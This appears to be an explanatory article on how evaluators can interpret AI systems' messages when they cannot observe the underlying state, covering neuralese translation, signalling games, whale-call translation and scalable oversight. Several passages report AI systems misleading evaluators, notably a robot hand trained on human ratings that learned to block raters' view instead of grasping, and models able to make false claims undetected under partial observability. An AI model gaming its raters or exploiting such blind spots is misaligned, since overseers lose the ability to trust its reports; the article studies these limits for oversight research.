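# Interpreting an AI's messages when the evaluator cannot observe what they are about

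## Reading a message when you cannot see what it is about

People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to judge messages about things they cannot see, much like a mechanic diagnosing a car over the telephone. The car's actual condition, such as whether the brake pads have worn through, is its *state*. The part of that state the caller has seen and heard is the caller's *observation*, and the caller's description is the *message*. The mechanic is the *evaluator*, who must interpret and judge the message without seeing the car. The mechanic then forms a *belief* about which faults are likely.

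Mechanics can sometimes diagnose a car correctly over the telephone. Ford and Weiss (2012), in *What Reference Librarians Can Learn from Car Talk*, listened to 152 calls to an American radio show on which two mechanics, the brothers Tom and Ray Magliozzi, gave advice about cars. The brothers asked more than four questions per call on average, for example about when a noise occurred or what color a fluid was. Ford and Weiss also heard eight follow-up calls, and in seven of them the diagnosis had been right, though eight is a small sample and the show picked the callers. The brothers also had three advantages that an evaluator of an AI system may lack: they had spent years looking at cars, their callers wanted help and had little reason to mislead them, and in about half the calls they sent the caller on to someone else, often a mechanic who could look at the car.

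### From a message to a belief

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change when a message arrives. Suppose that brakes make a noise for only two reasons, worn pads or a film of rust that will rub off by itself. Of every 100 callers with noisy brakes, 30 have worn pads and 70 have rust. Suppose also that 80% of the callers with worn pads describe the noise as "grinding", against 20% of the callers with rust. Then 24 callers with worn pads use the word, and so do 14 callers with rust. A mechanic who hears "grinding" should put the probability of worn pads at 24 out of 38, or 63%, up from 30% before the caller spoke. In symbols, for a state *s* and a message *m*:

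P(*s* | *m*) = P(*m* | *s*) × P(*s*) / Σ P(*m* | *s′*) × P(*s′*)

The sum at the bottom runs over all the possible states *s′*.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, treat the result of this calculation as the meaning of the message. This result is a *belief distribution*, the probabilities a listener gives to the possible states after receiving the message. Their formula also includes what the listener can already see, and two messages count as having the same meaning only if they lead to the same belief in every context where they occur. They assume only that the calculation is a fair model of how people and suitably trained neural networks respond, not that anyone does it in their head.

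The inference depends on the 80% and the 20%, which a mechanic learns by hearing what callers say and then inspecting their brakes. Someone who heard only the calls could count that 38 callers in 100 say "grinding", but could not tell from that count what the word means. The count would also be 38 if 10% of the callers with worn pads and 50% of the callers with rust used the word (3 plus 35). In that case, "grinding" should *lower* the probability of worn pads, to 3 out of 38, or about 8%. Inspecting the brakes adds *grounding*, which fixes the meaning of a message by its relation to states or observations of the world.

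The rule also works only for states that the listener has thought of, because a listener who starts by giving the true state a probability of zero will still give it zero after any message. In January 1997 a man called the Magliozzis about a "government van" that ran loudly for two minutes, more quietly for another six and a half, and then stopped with a jolt. The caller was the astronaut John Grunsfeld, in orbit, and the van was the space shuttle. The brothers worked this out from the sound of his voice on the line.

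### How use fixes meaning

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis offered a simple model of how signals get their meaning. In his example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a sexton knows whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere, who cannot see the soldiers, goes home or rides out with the matching warning. Two lanterns mean "by sea", though they don't resemble a boat, because they go with that state and both men act on the pairing. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, signals that begin with no link to any state can settle into reliable pairings of this kind, as long as sender and receiver have interests in common.

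People can learn which word goes with which object by watching. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people hear new words while they look at several unfamiliar objects. No single scene shows which word belongs to which object, and participants get no feedback on their guesses. But the correct object keeps appearing with its word while the others change, and adults and even 12-month-old infants learn from this. The reviewers caution that the experiments used few words and simple scenes, and that most of them tested memory immediately. All the participants could also see the objects, whereas the evaluator considered here cannot observe what the AI's messages are about.

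An observer who sees only some of the situations in which a signal is used can misjudge what it means. Vervet monkeys are the textbook case of animals with something like words, because they give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) ran a statistical classifier on 235 of these calls from females, and it matched 98.7% of them to the right predator. When they added similar-sounding calls from fights, the figure fell to 71.4%. Some of that drop is expected, because the classifier now had to choose among five situations instead of three. But the errors also had a pattern, with a number of calls from fights between groups classified as eagle or snake calls. Someone who had recorded the monkeys only when predators were nearby would have taken the "chutter" call to mean a snake, but monkeys also chutter at rival groups.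 *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* reports that longer observation has shown most of the links between calls and predators not to be one-to-one.

Even complete observation leaves some questions about meaning open. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears an unknown word, "gavagai", whenever a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that she can never be sure it means "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part", because the two are always present together. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. By the standard of Andreas and his co-authors, the two translations would hardly differ, since they pick out the same states, and the difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a rabbit is nearby. To be useful,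 observation only has to connect messages with the states that matter to the listener.

### Meaning and truth

A listener can know exactly what a message means without knowing whether it is true. Lewis defined a language as a rule that assigns each sentence a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. A sentence is true if the actual world is in its set. A mechanic who hears "the oil is full" over the telephone knows from past cars which situations fit those words, but needs evidence from the caller's car to tell whether it is in one of them.

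An interpreter who starts from nothing cannot easily separate the two questions, because whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and she knows neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the solution proposed by Quine's student Davidson. The interpreter puts herself in the speaker's situation, with the same rabbit in view, and assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe there. She then only has to work out the meaning. This works best for remarks about things they can both see. The further a remark is from the shared scene, the more ways there are to explain it.

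It also takes a speaker who is trying to be truthful. Lewis based his account of language on a convention of truthfulness and trust, but critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that people who want others to believe falsehoods have a reason to lie. If a garage reports worn pads for every car in order to sell pads, the words keep their ordinary meaning, but the report is now equally likely whether or not the pads are worn. By Bayes' rule, it leaves the probability of worn pads at 30%, where it started. The belief distribution therefore depends on the speaker's habits as well as the meaning of the words, and a customer can learn this garage's habits only if somebody looks at some of the pads.

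### Two states that look the same

The mechanic's predicament is called *partial observability*, which means that observations do not determine the state. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write O(*s*) for what a human sees when the state is *s*. Problems arise when two different states look the same to the human, so that O(*s*₁) = O(*s*₂).

Suppose a computer's screen looks the same whether a repair succeeded or failed, and an AI system sends the message "the repair worked" in both cases. The evaluator sees the same screen and the same words each time, so it has no basis for accepting the claim in one case and rejecting it in the other. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves more generally that anything a judge works out from its perceptions is the same for any two inputs it cannot tell apart. The evaluator may have a sensible estimate of how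 often repairs fail, but that estimate does not verify the claim about this repair.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example in which people rated a robot hand's attempts to grasp an object, working from flat pictures of a three-dimensional scene. Training on those ratings taught the hand to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference in the pictures. The same problem arises with statements, since partial observability makes it possible for a model to lie without anyone catching it, as Lang and colleagues point out.

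The hand was trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method that developers now use widely for language models. RLHF trains a model to produce what human raters prefer. The raters compare or score outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their judgments, and further training steers the original model toward outputs with high predicted scores. A rater's mistake therefore becomes part of what the model learns to do.

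### Lack of access and lack of competence

Evaluators fail for two reasons. An evaluator with a *lack of access* would understand the relevant facts but cannot see them, while one with a *lack of competence* can see the facts but cannot tell what follows from them. One way to tell which problem an evaluator has is to imagine showing them everything. If the mechanic on the telephone could see the car on a lift, most of the difficulty would go away, but the same view would barely help a caller who knows nothing about brakes.

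In their survey of RLHF, Casper and colleagues class partial observability as a problem that better methods within RLHF could address. But they call tasks that are too hard to judge a fundamental limitation, because people can give poor feedback on them even with perfect information and plenty of time. One of their examples is a 2022 study by Saunders and others, in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

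More recent work also treats evaluators' access to information as a separate issue. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions and using software tools. It sorts their evaluators by the information each can use, such as the rules the agent had to follow or the reference answers, and declines to rank evaluators with different access on a single leaderboard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) concerns competence, and argues that non-specialists cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate. They can read all of the advice but lack the medical knowledge to assess it.

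In one example of a hidden-information task, a chatbot answers a question from web pages that the user never opens, and the user then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A superhuman task can involve no hidden information. For example, a chess program may recommend a move when the whole board is visible, yet no human player can say why the move is better than the alternatives.

Long tasks, such as a programming job on which an agent works for hours and leaves thousands of lines of logs, tend to produce two problems at once. The first is that hardly anyone reads all the lines, so most of the record goes unseen in practice even though nobody has hidden it. Casper and colleagues call this "effective partial observability". The second is that even someone who read the whole log could fail to notice that a small change near the beginning caused a failure near the end. More time would let a reader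 finish the log, but it wouldn't necessarily help them notice that connection.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully evaluate unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a weaker but trusted judge has to evaluate the output of a powerful, untrusted model and may use that model or others like it for help.

The nine cases below use different substitutes for observation. Translators of *neuralese*, the number vectors that neural networks learn to exchange, could use the states of a driving game, even though the cars in it could not see each other. Researchers studying agent codes and whale calls have no shared observations, so they look for patterns in the messages themselves. To test text descriptions of a language model's internal activations, researchers try to reconstruct the activations from the text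 alone. Raters with an incomplete installation log rely on their beliefs about what is missing. Attempts to ask a model what the cameras do not show depend on the model's own knowledge. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who cannot read the text in question or, in other experiments, cannot solve the problem. Later events provide a check on messages in the board game Diplomacy and on concepts from superhuman chess. People reviewing long agent runs have to rely on the parts of the record they see.

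## Translating the messages of cars that cannot see each other

Andreas and colleagues tested their method of translating neuralese on a driving game in which two cars must pass each other in thick fog. A neural network drives each car. At every step, it receives the car's position, direction and goal on an eight-by-eight grid, along with a message from the other car. It then moves forward or back, turns, or waits, and sends a message in return. Each message is a list of 64 numbers, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. The networks earn rewards for reaching their goals without a collision, and training adjusts both their messages and their driving.

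Pairs of trained networks completed 71% of their games, but the numbers they exchanged do not show how. The cars might have been sending exact coordinates at every step, or only announcing when they entered and left the intersection, and either could work. To find out, the researchers needed English messages to translate into. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 25 cents a game to play in pairs, sending messages of one to three words. This gave them 382 games and more than 2,000 messages. They also used two simpler "reference games", in which a speaker and a listener both see two colors, or two photographs of birds, and the speaker must send a message that lets the listener pick the right one.

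### Comparing beliefs instead of words

Translation software usually learns from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody writes in both English and neuralese. A translator could instead look up the states in which a network sends a certain vector, and choose the phrase that people use most often in those states. This rule can favor phrases that people use in every situation. Suppose that drivers say "OK" 60% of the time, whatever is happening, and that when they brake they say "braking" the other 40%. If a network sends a certain vector only when its car brakes, the rule would translate the vector as "OK", and a listener couldn't infer from that word that the car is braking.

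Andreas and colleagues therefore compare the beliefs that messages produce. With *s* for the speaker's situation and *c* for the context, meaning what the listener can already see, the formula from the brake-pad example becomes

β(*m*, *c*) = P(*s* | *m*, *c*) = P(*m* | *s*) × P(*s*, *c*) / Σ P(*m* | *s′*) × P(*s′*, *c*)

The method works for both phrases and vectors because it requires only the probability that a message is sent in each situation.

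The next step is to measure how far apart two beliefs are. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two beliefs β and β′ give to each situation:

D(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(*s*) × log [β(*s*) / β′(*s*)]

The divergence is 0 when the two beliefs are identical. If the original message makes a listener certain of a situation and the translation gives that situation a probability of 50%, the divergence is 1 bit. At 25%, it is 2 bits. (Bits come from base-2 logarithms. Natural logarithms give *nats*, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) Swapping the two beliefs can change the divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Here the belief from the original message always comes first.

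Two messages might produce the same belief in one context and different beliefs in another, so the translation score *q* is an average:

q(*m*, *m′*) = Σ P(*s*, *c* | *m*, *m′*) × D(β(*m*, *c*) ‖ β(*m′*, *c*))

The sum covers all situations and contexts, and gives the most weight to those in which speakers would likely use both messages. The best translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest score.

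All but the smallest games have too many combinations of situations and contexts to add up, so the researchers estimate *q* from a sample. They draw a situation and a context at random, and add a few "distractors", which are other situations the speaker could have been in, given what the listener sees. They calculate how likely the vector and the phrase are in each of these situations, turn those likelihoods into two small belief distributions, one for the vector and one for the phrase, and calculate the divergence between them. They repeat this for many draws and take the weighted average. They do the same for every phrase on the list. For the driving game, the list contained each message that the human players had sent more than three times.

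### Why "hexagon" becomes "many"

A translator could also aim to preserve what a message leads the listener to do, which is its meaning on a *pragmatic* view. On a *semantic* view, its meaning is the belief it gives a listener about the speaker's situation.

The two views can disagree, as in an example from Andreas and colleagues. One language has a separate name for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. The shape with few sides is large. Of the two with many sides, the hexagon is large and the other is small.

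A translator has to render "hexagon" for a listener who knows only the words "few" and "many". "Many" produces the belief closest to the truth but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. "Few" is false, but it is the only word that guarantees the listener pulls the right lever. A pragmatic translator would choose "few", misleading the listener to get a good result.

The researchers chose the semantic view because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what a network was doing. This matters for an evaluator because a supervisor who acts correctly on a false account of the situation will still believe that account when the next decision depends on something else, such as the number of sides.

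### How much reward a translation can cost

Choosing translations for true beliefs rather than good results can reduce the listener's reward, and *Proposition 1* limits the loss. Andreas and colleagues proved it for a simplified game in which a speaker sends one message and a listener takes one action, for a reward between 0 and 1. The listener must be rational, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the score *q* between a message and its translation is at most *D*, then a listener who gets the translation earns on average at most √(2*D*) less than one who understands the original.

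The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. It implies that if *q* is at most *D*, the probabilities of any event under the two beliefs differ by at most √(*D*/2) on average. For any fixed action, swapping one belief for the other changes the expected reward by no more than that. The proof makes this swap twice, first from the original belief to the translated one, which the listener uses to choose its action, and then back to the original, which determines what the action is really worth. The two changes add up to at most √(2*D*).

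With *D* measured in nats, a score of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1, a tenth of the whole range of rewards, and a score of 0.02 limits it to 0.2. At 0.5 the limit reaches 1, which any listener satisfies anyway, so the guarantee is useful only for translations that are already close. It does not help with "hexagon". If the three shapes are equally likely, "many" leaves a 50% chance of the wrong shape, which is a divergence of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and gives a limit of 1.18.

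*Proposition 2* allows for people playing in different ways. Some drivers might give their position in coordinates and others might give it relative to something on the map, with no phrases in common. If one group's phrases match the network's vectors perfectly, with a score of 0, and no other group's phrases do, the method will translate every vector into that group's phrases, even if hardly anyone belongs to the group. A rule that looked for the most frequent phrase could easily miss that group's phrases. But the proposition assumes that somebody plays the way the network does. If nobody does, the method will still return the phrase with the lowest score, however poor the match.

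### Results on the road

Andreas and colleagues used a guessing game to test whether translations gave listeners correct beliefs. The listener received a translated message and two possible states, and had to say which one the speaker had been in. Random guessing would be right half the time. They compared their method with a translator that chose phrases at random and with the conventional one, which chose the phrase that occurred most often with the vector. A second test measured how well a network drove when its partner's messages were translated before reaching it.

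| Translator | Correct guesses, neuralese to English | Correct guesses, English to neuralese | Driving reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 64% |
| Conventional rule | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 67% |
| Matching beliefs | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.54 | 67% |

Matching beliefs was the best translation method, but translation still lost much of what the messages conveyed. Networks listening to other networks guessed right 85% of the time and earned a reward of 1.93, and untranslated English messages led to 77% correct guesses. Matching beliefs earned a reward of 1.54 on 100 test games, only slightly better than the conventional rule's 1.49.

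The researchers replaced human listeners for English with a "model human", a simple statistical model fitted to the recorded games that scores how well a phrase goes with a state. It agreed with real people 77% of the time on both the driving task and the birds, and 83% on the colors. That is reasonable for a stand-in, but a real driver might do somewhat better or worse than 0.57. For the driving test, the researchers replayed real people's recorded moves and messages exactly. A recorded driver cannot react to what it hears, so this test provides little evidence about translation from neuralese into English.

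The method worked better on the reference games. For colors, the model human picked the right one 86% of the time from neuralese translated by belief matching, compared with 72% under the conventional rule. It was right only 83% of the time from descriptions that people had written in English, which suggests that the networks had found a more effective way to describe colors than people had, and that translation preserved this advantage. For birds, the figures were 75% with belief matching and 57% with the conventional rule.

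### Where the method needs states

The cars could not see each other, but the researchers could see both of them. They used this at four points:

- They needed the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of situation and context. They took it from the game itself, whose rules they knew, and drew the samples and distractors from it.
- They needed the speaker's policy, meaning the probability that a network sends a given vector in a given state. To estimate it, they trained another model to imitate the network's messages from what the network observed.
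- They needed transcripts of people playing the same game, with a record of each player's position, direction, goal and map next to each message. Chat logs alone would not have been enough.
- They needed the true state again to mark the guesses in the test.

Andreas and colleagues state the condition in their slides for a talk on the work, concluding that meanings can be represented compactly "if we have access to world states".

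A small example shows what happens when part of the state is missing. Suppose a car is either near the intersection or far from it, and either braking or not, with all four states equally likely. It sends a certain vector exactly when it brakes. Human drivers say "braking" whenever they brake and "not braking" whenever they don't, and they may say "OK" with the same probability in every state. The listener sees only the message.

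With full records, the vector and "braking" produce the same belief, 50% for near and braking and 50% for far and braking, so the divergence is 0. "OK" leaves all four states at 25%. The two braking states each add 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits to its divergence from the vector, for a total of 1 bit. "Not braking" gives zero probability to the states in which the car sends the vector, so its divergence is infinite.

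Now suppose the records show only whether the car was near the intersection or far from it. Half the uses of the vector happen near the intersection and half far from it, and the same is true of each of the three phrases.

| Phrase | Divergence with full states | Divergence when only near or far is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| "braking" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "OK" | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| "not braking" | infinite | 0 bits |

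The method now rates a correct translation, an empty one and the exact opposite as equally perfect. Nothing in the score gives the failure away, and recording more games would not help. (The example compares the beliefs directly and leaves out the outer average in *q*. That average covers situations in which speakers might use both messages, and no such situation exists for the vector and "not braking".)

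In a real game the missing fact would often be related to something in the records. If cars brake 80% of the time when they are near and 20% of the time when they are far, then the vector points to "near" with a probability of 80%. "Not braking" points to "far" just as strongly, and its divergence from the vector rises to 1.2 bits. "OK" moves to about 0.28 bits, so an interpreter could rule out both. But if drivers also say "watch out" 80% of the time when they are near and 20% of the time when they are far, whether or not they brake, that phrase would score 0, the same as "braking", and nothing in the records would separate them.

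### Can successful coordination replace observation?

If agents that coordinate well must understand each other's signals, the interpreter may not need to see the states as long as the cars keep avoiding each other. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that earlier research on how agents develop signals had generally assumed that good coordination implies understanding, and they tested this assumption with a very simple game.

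Two agents are in separate rooms. The sender sees red or green and sends a signal. The receiver hears the signal and opens or closes a switch. Both get the same reward, but the sender never sees the switch, the receiver never sees the color, and neither knows which action goes with which color. They swap roles from round to round and repeat whatever has earned them rewards.

After 10,000 rounds the pairs were earning full reward. The researchers then checked whether a sender would have responded to its own signal as the receiver did. In about 40% of the runs the sender would almost always have responded the same way, and in another 40% it almost never would have. Kondylidis and colleagues call the second outcome a successful misunderstanding.

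Such a misunderstanding can last because each direction of the conversation has its own code. Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and agent B learns to open the switch when it hears "ba". When B is the sender, it uses "ba" for green, and A learns to close the switch. Both codes work, and no reward depends on whether they agree. If A assumed that B also used "ba" for red, it would wrongly conclude from its own behavior that red calls for closing the switch.

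When a third agent joined, groups that had started from a misunderstanding could not learn to coordinate with it, and the average reward across all runs was still only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. When three agents learned together from the start and all of them interacted, they nearly always developed a shared code. The third agent has to understand both A and B with a single set of responses, which links the code A uses with B to the code B uses with A. The misunderstandings returned when two of the three agents did not interact with each other. The agents in this study are far simpler than neural networks, though the researchers got the same pattern with three colors and three actions.

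Adding a newcomer is therefore a useful test of whether agents share a code, but it would not tell an outsider what the code means. Three agents who agree perfectly earn full reward whether "ba" means red or green, so someone who saw only signals and rewards could not tell which it meant.

In the driving game, a network and a recorded human driver completed 64% of their games with a random translator between them and 67% with the best translator. The conventional rule matched the best translator on completed games, even though it did no better than chance at conveying the speaker's state. Cars on a mostly empty map can often get past each other without understanding each other's messages.

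The question has become more practical because agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now exchange internal number vectors as well as text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, describes these vectors as opaque without extra tools. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested what such messages contribute by swapping them between problems. One copy of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, passed vectors to another copy that was solving competition mathematics problems. Receiving a message raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, and receiving one produced for a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on information about the problem being solved. The test covered only 60 problems, and the exact split is uncertain, but a larger version of the model also kept most of its gain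 with the wrong messages.

Swapping messages is a better test than counting successes because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of getting any message at all, but it doesn't reveal what the content is. Without the correct answers to the problems, Zhang and Emu could measure whether swapping a message changed the receiver's predictions, but they needed the answers to tell whether the message had helped.

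### What later work still assumes

Since 2017, some researchers have tried to translate agent codes without paired examples, as Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) did in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. In other recent work, researchers still obtain states by various means.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm that looks for rules in messages about images. A speaker network receives an image and sends a string of symbols, and a listener network has to pick the same image out of a set. The algorithm groups the messages by a known attribute of the images, such as the first shape in the picture. It looks for positions in the string where all messages in a group have the same symbol, and discards positions that never change. In one set of agents, trained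 on drawings of two shapes, seven of the ten positions never changed. A particular combination of symbols in the other three meant that both shapes were filled in but different from each other. No symbol was related to how the shapes were arranged.

The researchers could discover that last fact only because they had labels for the arrangement. In their other experiment, with photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners picked the right photograph about 95% of the time, yet similar messages did not go with similar attributes. Vanderplaetse and colleagues take this to mean that each message stands for one whole concept instead of being built from parts. But the messages might also have depended on features of the photographs that nobody had labeled, which an algorithm that starts from the labels could not find.

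Agents can also learn a code from each other. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents treat a sick alien. One agent could see the symptoms, the other had the treatment manual, and every character they sent used up part of a budget. When the budget was tight and the agents had a chance to agree on conventions between rounds, the stronger models invented codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant playing a gentle tone near all six faces of the cube-shaped alien for 12 seconds, starting on the left.

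The researchers then replaced the agent that saw the symptoms with a newcomer. It had never seen the discussions in which the others had defined their terms, but it could look back at up to ten earlier rounds. On average, newcomers did better the more rounds they saw, though some codes were much harder to learn than others. Even Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that never invented a code of its own, learned to use some of them to a degree. This is encouraging for evaluators less capable than the systems they supervise. But the newcomers, like the translators of neuralese, saw each message together with what had happened in the game. The experiment did not include newcomers who saw only the messages. The newcomers could also ask their partner questions such as "P7?", and the partner had every reason to answer truthfully. Seeing more rounds did not make them ask less often about symbols they couldn't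 break down into parts.

Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, go furthest in interpreting messages without access to states. Their speaker knows where a goal is on a grid, and the listener, which knows only its own position, has to walk there. The interpreter sees only the message and the listener's moves, not the goal or the starting position. Suppose the moves on a four-by-four grid are right, right and up. A sensible listener wouldn't walk into a wall or away from the goal, so it must have started in one of the two left-hand columns, and the goal must be in the top three rows of the two right-hand columns. Another walk after the same message narrows down the goal further.

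A neural network that learned to make this kind of inference on a five-by-five grid found the exact goal for 12 of the 25 messages. It was one square off for 12 others and within two squares for the last. Guessing would get one in 25 right, so behavior can make up for much of what an interpreter cannot observe, at least in a small world. The inference depends on knowing which actions are rewarded in which states, which Kondylidis and colleagues deliberately kept from their agents. In the braking example, an interpreter who knew the rules of the game could watch the other car drive on after each signal and work out that the first car was giving way.

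This works only if the interpreter knows how the world responds to each move and what the agents are trying to achieve, and if the agents are good at achieving it. Cope and McBurney generated the walks with the same policy that their decoder used to interpret them, so the decoder had the right model of the listener from the start. They also point out that several strategies can be equally good. A listener that goes up after a message may have received a direction, "go up", or a destination, "go to tile 9". The inference fails if the interpreter has not considered the strategy that the agents use.

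## Translating without shared observations: agent codes and whale calls

Andreas and colleagues could look up the state behind every vector, and Cope and McBurney's decoder had data on the listener's movements. A biologist with a recording of sperm whales may have only the clicks. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked whether the clicks alone could be enough for translation. They worked with Project CETI, an organization that records sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. They defined a correct translation as the one a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give.

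Their method chooses a translator by the English it produces. A translator here is a fixed rule that turns each message into English, for example by always replacing a given word with the same English word. The method considers a whole set of such rules and picks the one whose translations are the most plausible when taken together:

θ̂ = argmax Σ log ρ(*f*_θ(*xᵢ*))

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the recorded messages, *f*_θ is a candidate translator, and ρ is the plausibility of an English text. A language model can supply ρ. For example, GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father" in place of "mother". Plausibility also depends on who is talking. GPT-3 assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of the same sentence about a giant squid. When the text began with "A sperm whale said:", the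 squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger sentence.

### Sharks, salmon and herring

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a food chain. The English text has four sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). The Welsh text has three: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog".

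"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does that in the English sentences. "Eog" is the only other animal in a sentence with "siarc", so it means "salmon", and "bennog" must then mean "herring". There are 24 ways to match three Welsh animals to four English ones, and only this one turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence on the English list. The translation is roughly correct, and finding it didn't require observing any of the animals.

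But suppose the Welsh text never mentioned sharks eating sharks. The two remaining sentences would be that siarc eat eog and that eog eat bennog. This food chain fits sharks, salmon and herring, but it also fits salmon, herring and mysidacea. Both translations give only true English sentences, so rereading the Welsh would not help anyone choose between them.

A language model translating the messages might not mention the second possibility. In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) gave models puzzles in invented languages and told them to abstain if the clues allowed more than one answer. The four models that reliably followed the answer format, all from the Qwen2.5 family, answered about as often when the clues were insufficient as when they were sufficient. A much larger model that could write out its reasoning did better, but it got everything right in only 11 of 192 groups of related puzzles.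 None of these models was among the strongest of 2026.

### How much error remains

Goldwasser and colleagues proved limits on the error for two simplified kinds of language. The first resembles the food chain. Each language is a web of words, and each sentence reports a link between two of them. With a probability of at least 99%, the chosen translator satisfies

err ≤ O( log *n* / (α² *d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*) )

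- err is the share of source sentences that the translator gets wrong.
- *n* is the number of words in the English web, and *r* is the number in the source web.
- *d* is the average number of links per word. The full theorem writes it as *p* × *r*, where *p* is the probability that one word links to another.
- α measures how far the two webs agree. At 1 they have the same links between the words they share, and near 0 their links are unrelated.
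- *m* is the number of source sentences observed.
- O means "up to a constant factor".

More recordings shrink only the part that contains *m*. Even with unlimited data, an error of up to log *n* / (α² *d*) can remain because of ambiguities like the two chains. More links reduce this error, since a wrong translation of "siarc" might fit two sentences by luck but is unlikely to fit two hundred. This is why richer languages are easier to translate, at least in theory. Agreement matters even more, because halving α quadruples the number of links a language needs for the same guarantee.

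The constants in the full theorem are large. If half of all possible links exist and the two webs agree perfectly, the theorem limits the remaining error to about 47% for languages of 10,000 words and about 6% for 100,000. The method can do better in practice. In simulations with ten English words, too few for the theorem to guarantee anything, the error still fell when the webs agreed more and when the source language had more words.

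The other kind of language has no words or grammar that a translator could use. The two languages only have some nonsense in common, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", which nobody would say in either. The limit is

err = O( ln |Θ| / (α × min(*m*, |*T*|)) )

|Θ| is the number of candidate translators, and |*T*| is the number of different texts in the source language. α is now the share of texts, at most half, that are nonsense in both languages, and *m* is the number of texts observed.

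A short calculation roughly explains this. If a translator gets a share ε of texts wrong, and a wrong translation is nonsense with probability α, then each message is translated into nonsense with probability εα. The translator produces no nonsense over *m* messages with probability (1 − εα)^*m*, or about e^(−εα*m*). To rule out all such translators among |Θ| candidates, εα*m* has to exceed ln |Θ|, so the error that can remain is about ln |Θ| / (α*m*). Once the interpreter has seen every text, more messages don't help, and an error of about ln |Θ| / (α|*T*|) remains. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some sets of translators, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

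A language with more texts again gives a wrong translator more chances to make a mistake. But the translator has to be much simpler than the language. If it could translate every text by a separate rule, ln |Θ| would be larger than |*T*| and the guarantee would be useless.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that a bad translator gets caught in a "web of deceit". Suppose it translates "reef" as "ocean basin". A whale could plausibly say that it has just returned from the ocean basin. But if the whale then mentions the many sea turtles there, the passage becomes about 1,000 times less plausible than the correct translation, because turtles do not live at the bottom of the deep ocean. Replacing "turtles" with another word would make other conversations less plausible.

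A translator that swaps "left" and "right" everywhere may still produce sensible English. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that only supervision, such as some known translations, can resolve this ambiguity. Arithmetic has the same ambiguity. Doubling every number turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 4 + 6 = 10, which is also true. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), neural networks learned to add in two languages, on a number circle with 113 positions. The networks represented answers in the two languages with very similar overall structure (an overlap of 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random representations). But reading one language's answers with the other's vocabulary gave the right number only 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance.

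Extra knowledge about the source can help. According to *Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable-Level* (2025), matching recorded speech to unrelated text is impossible in general, but it has a unique answer if the learner knows where syllables begin and end and the language meets some mild conditions.

### Translating agents' messages about photographs

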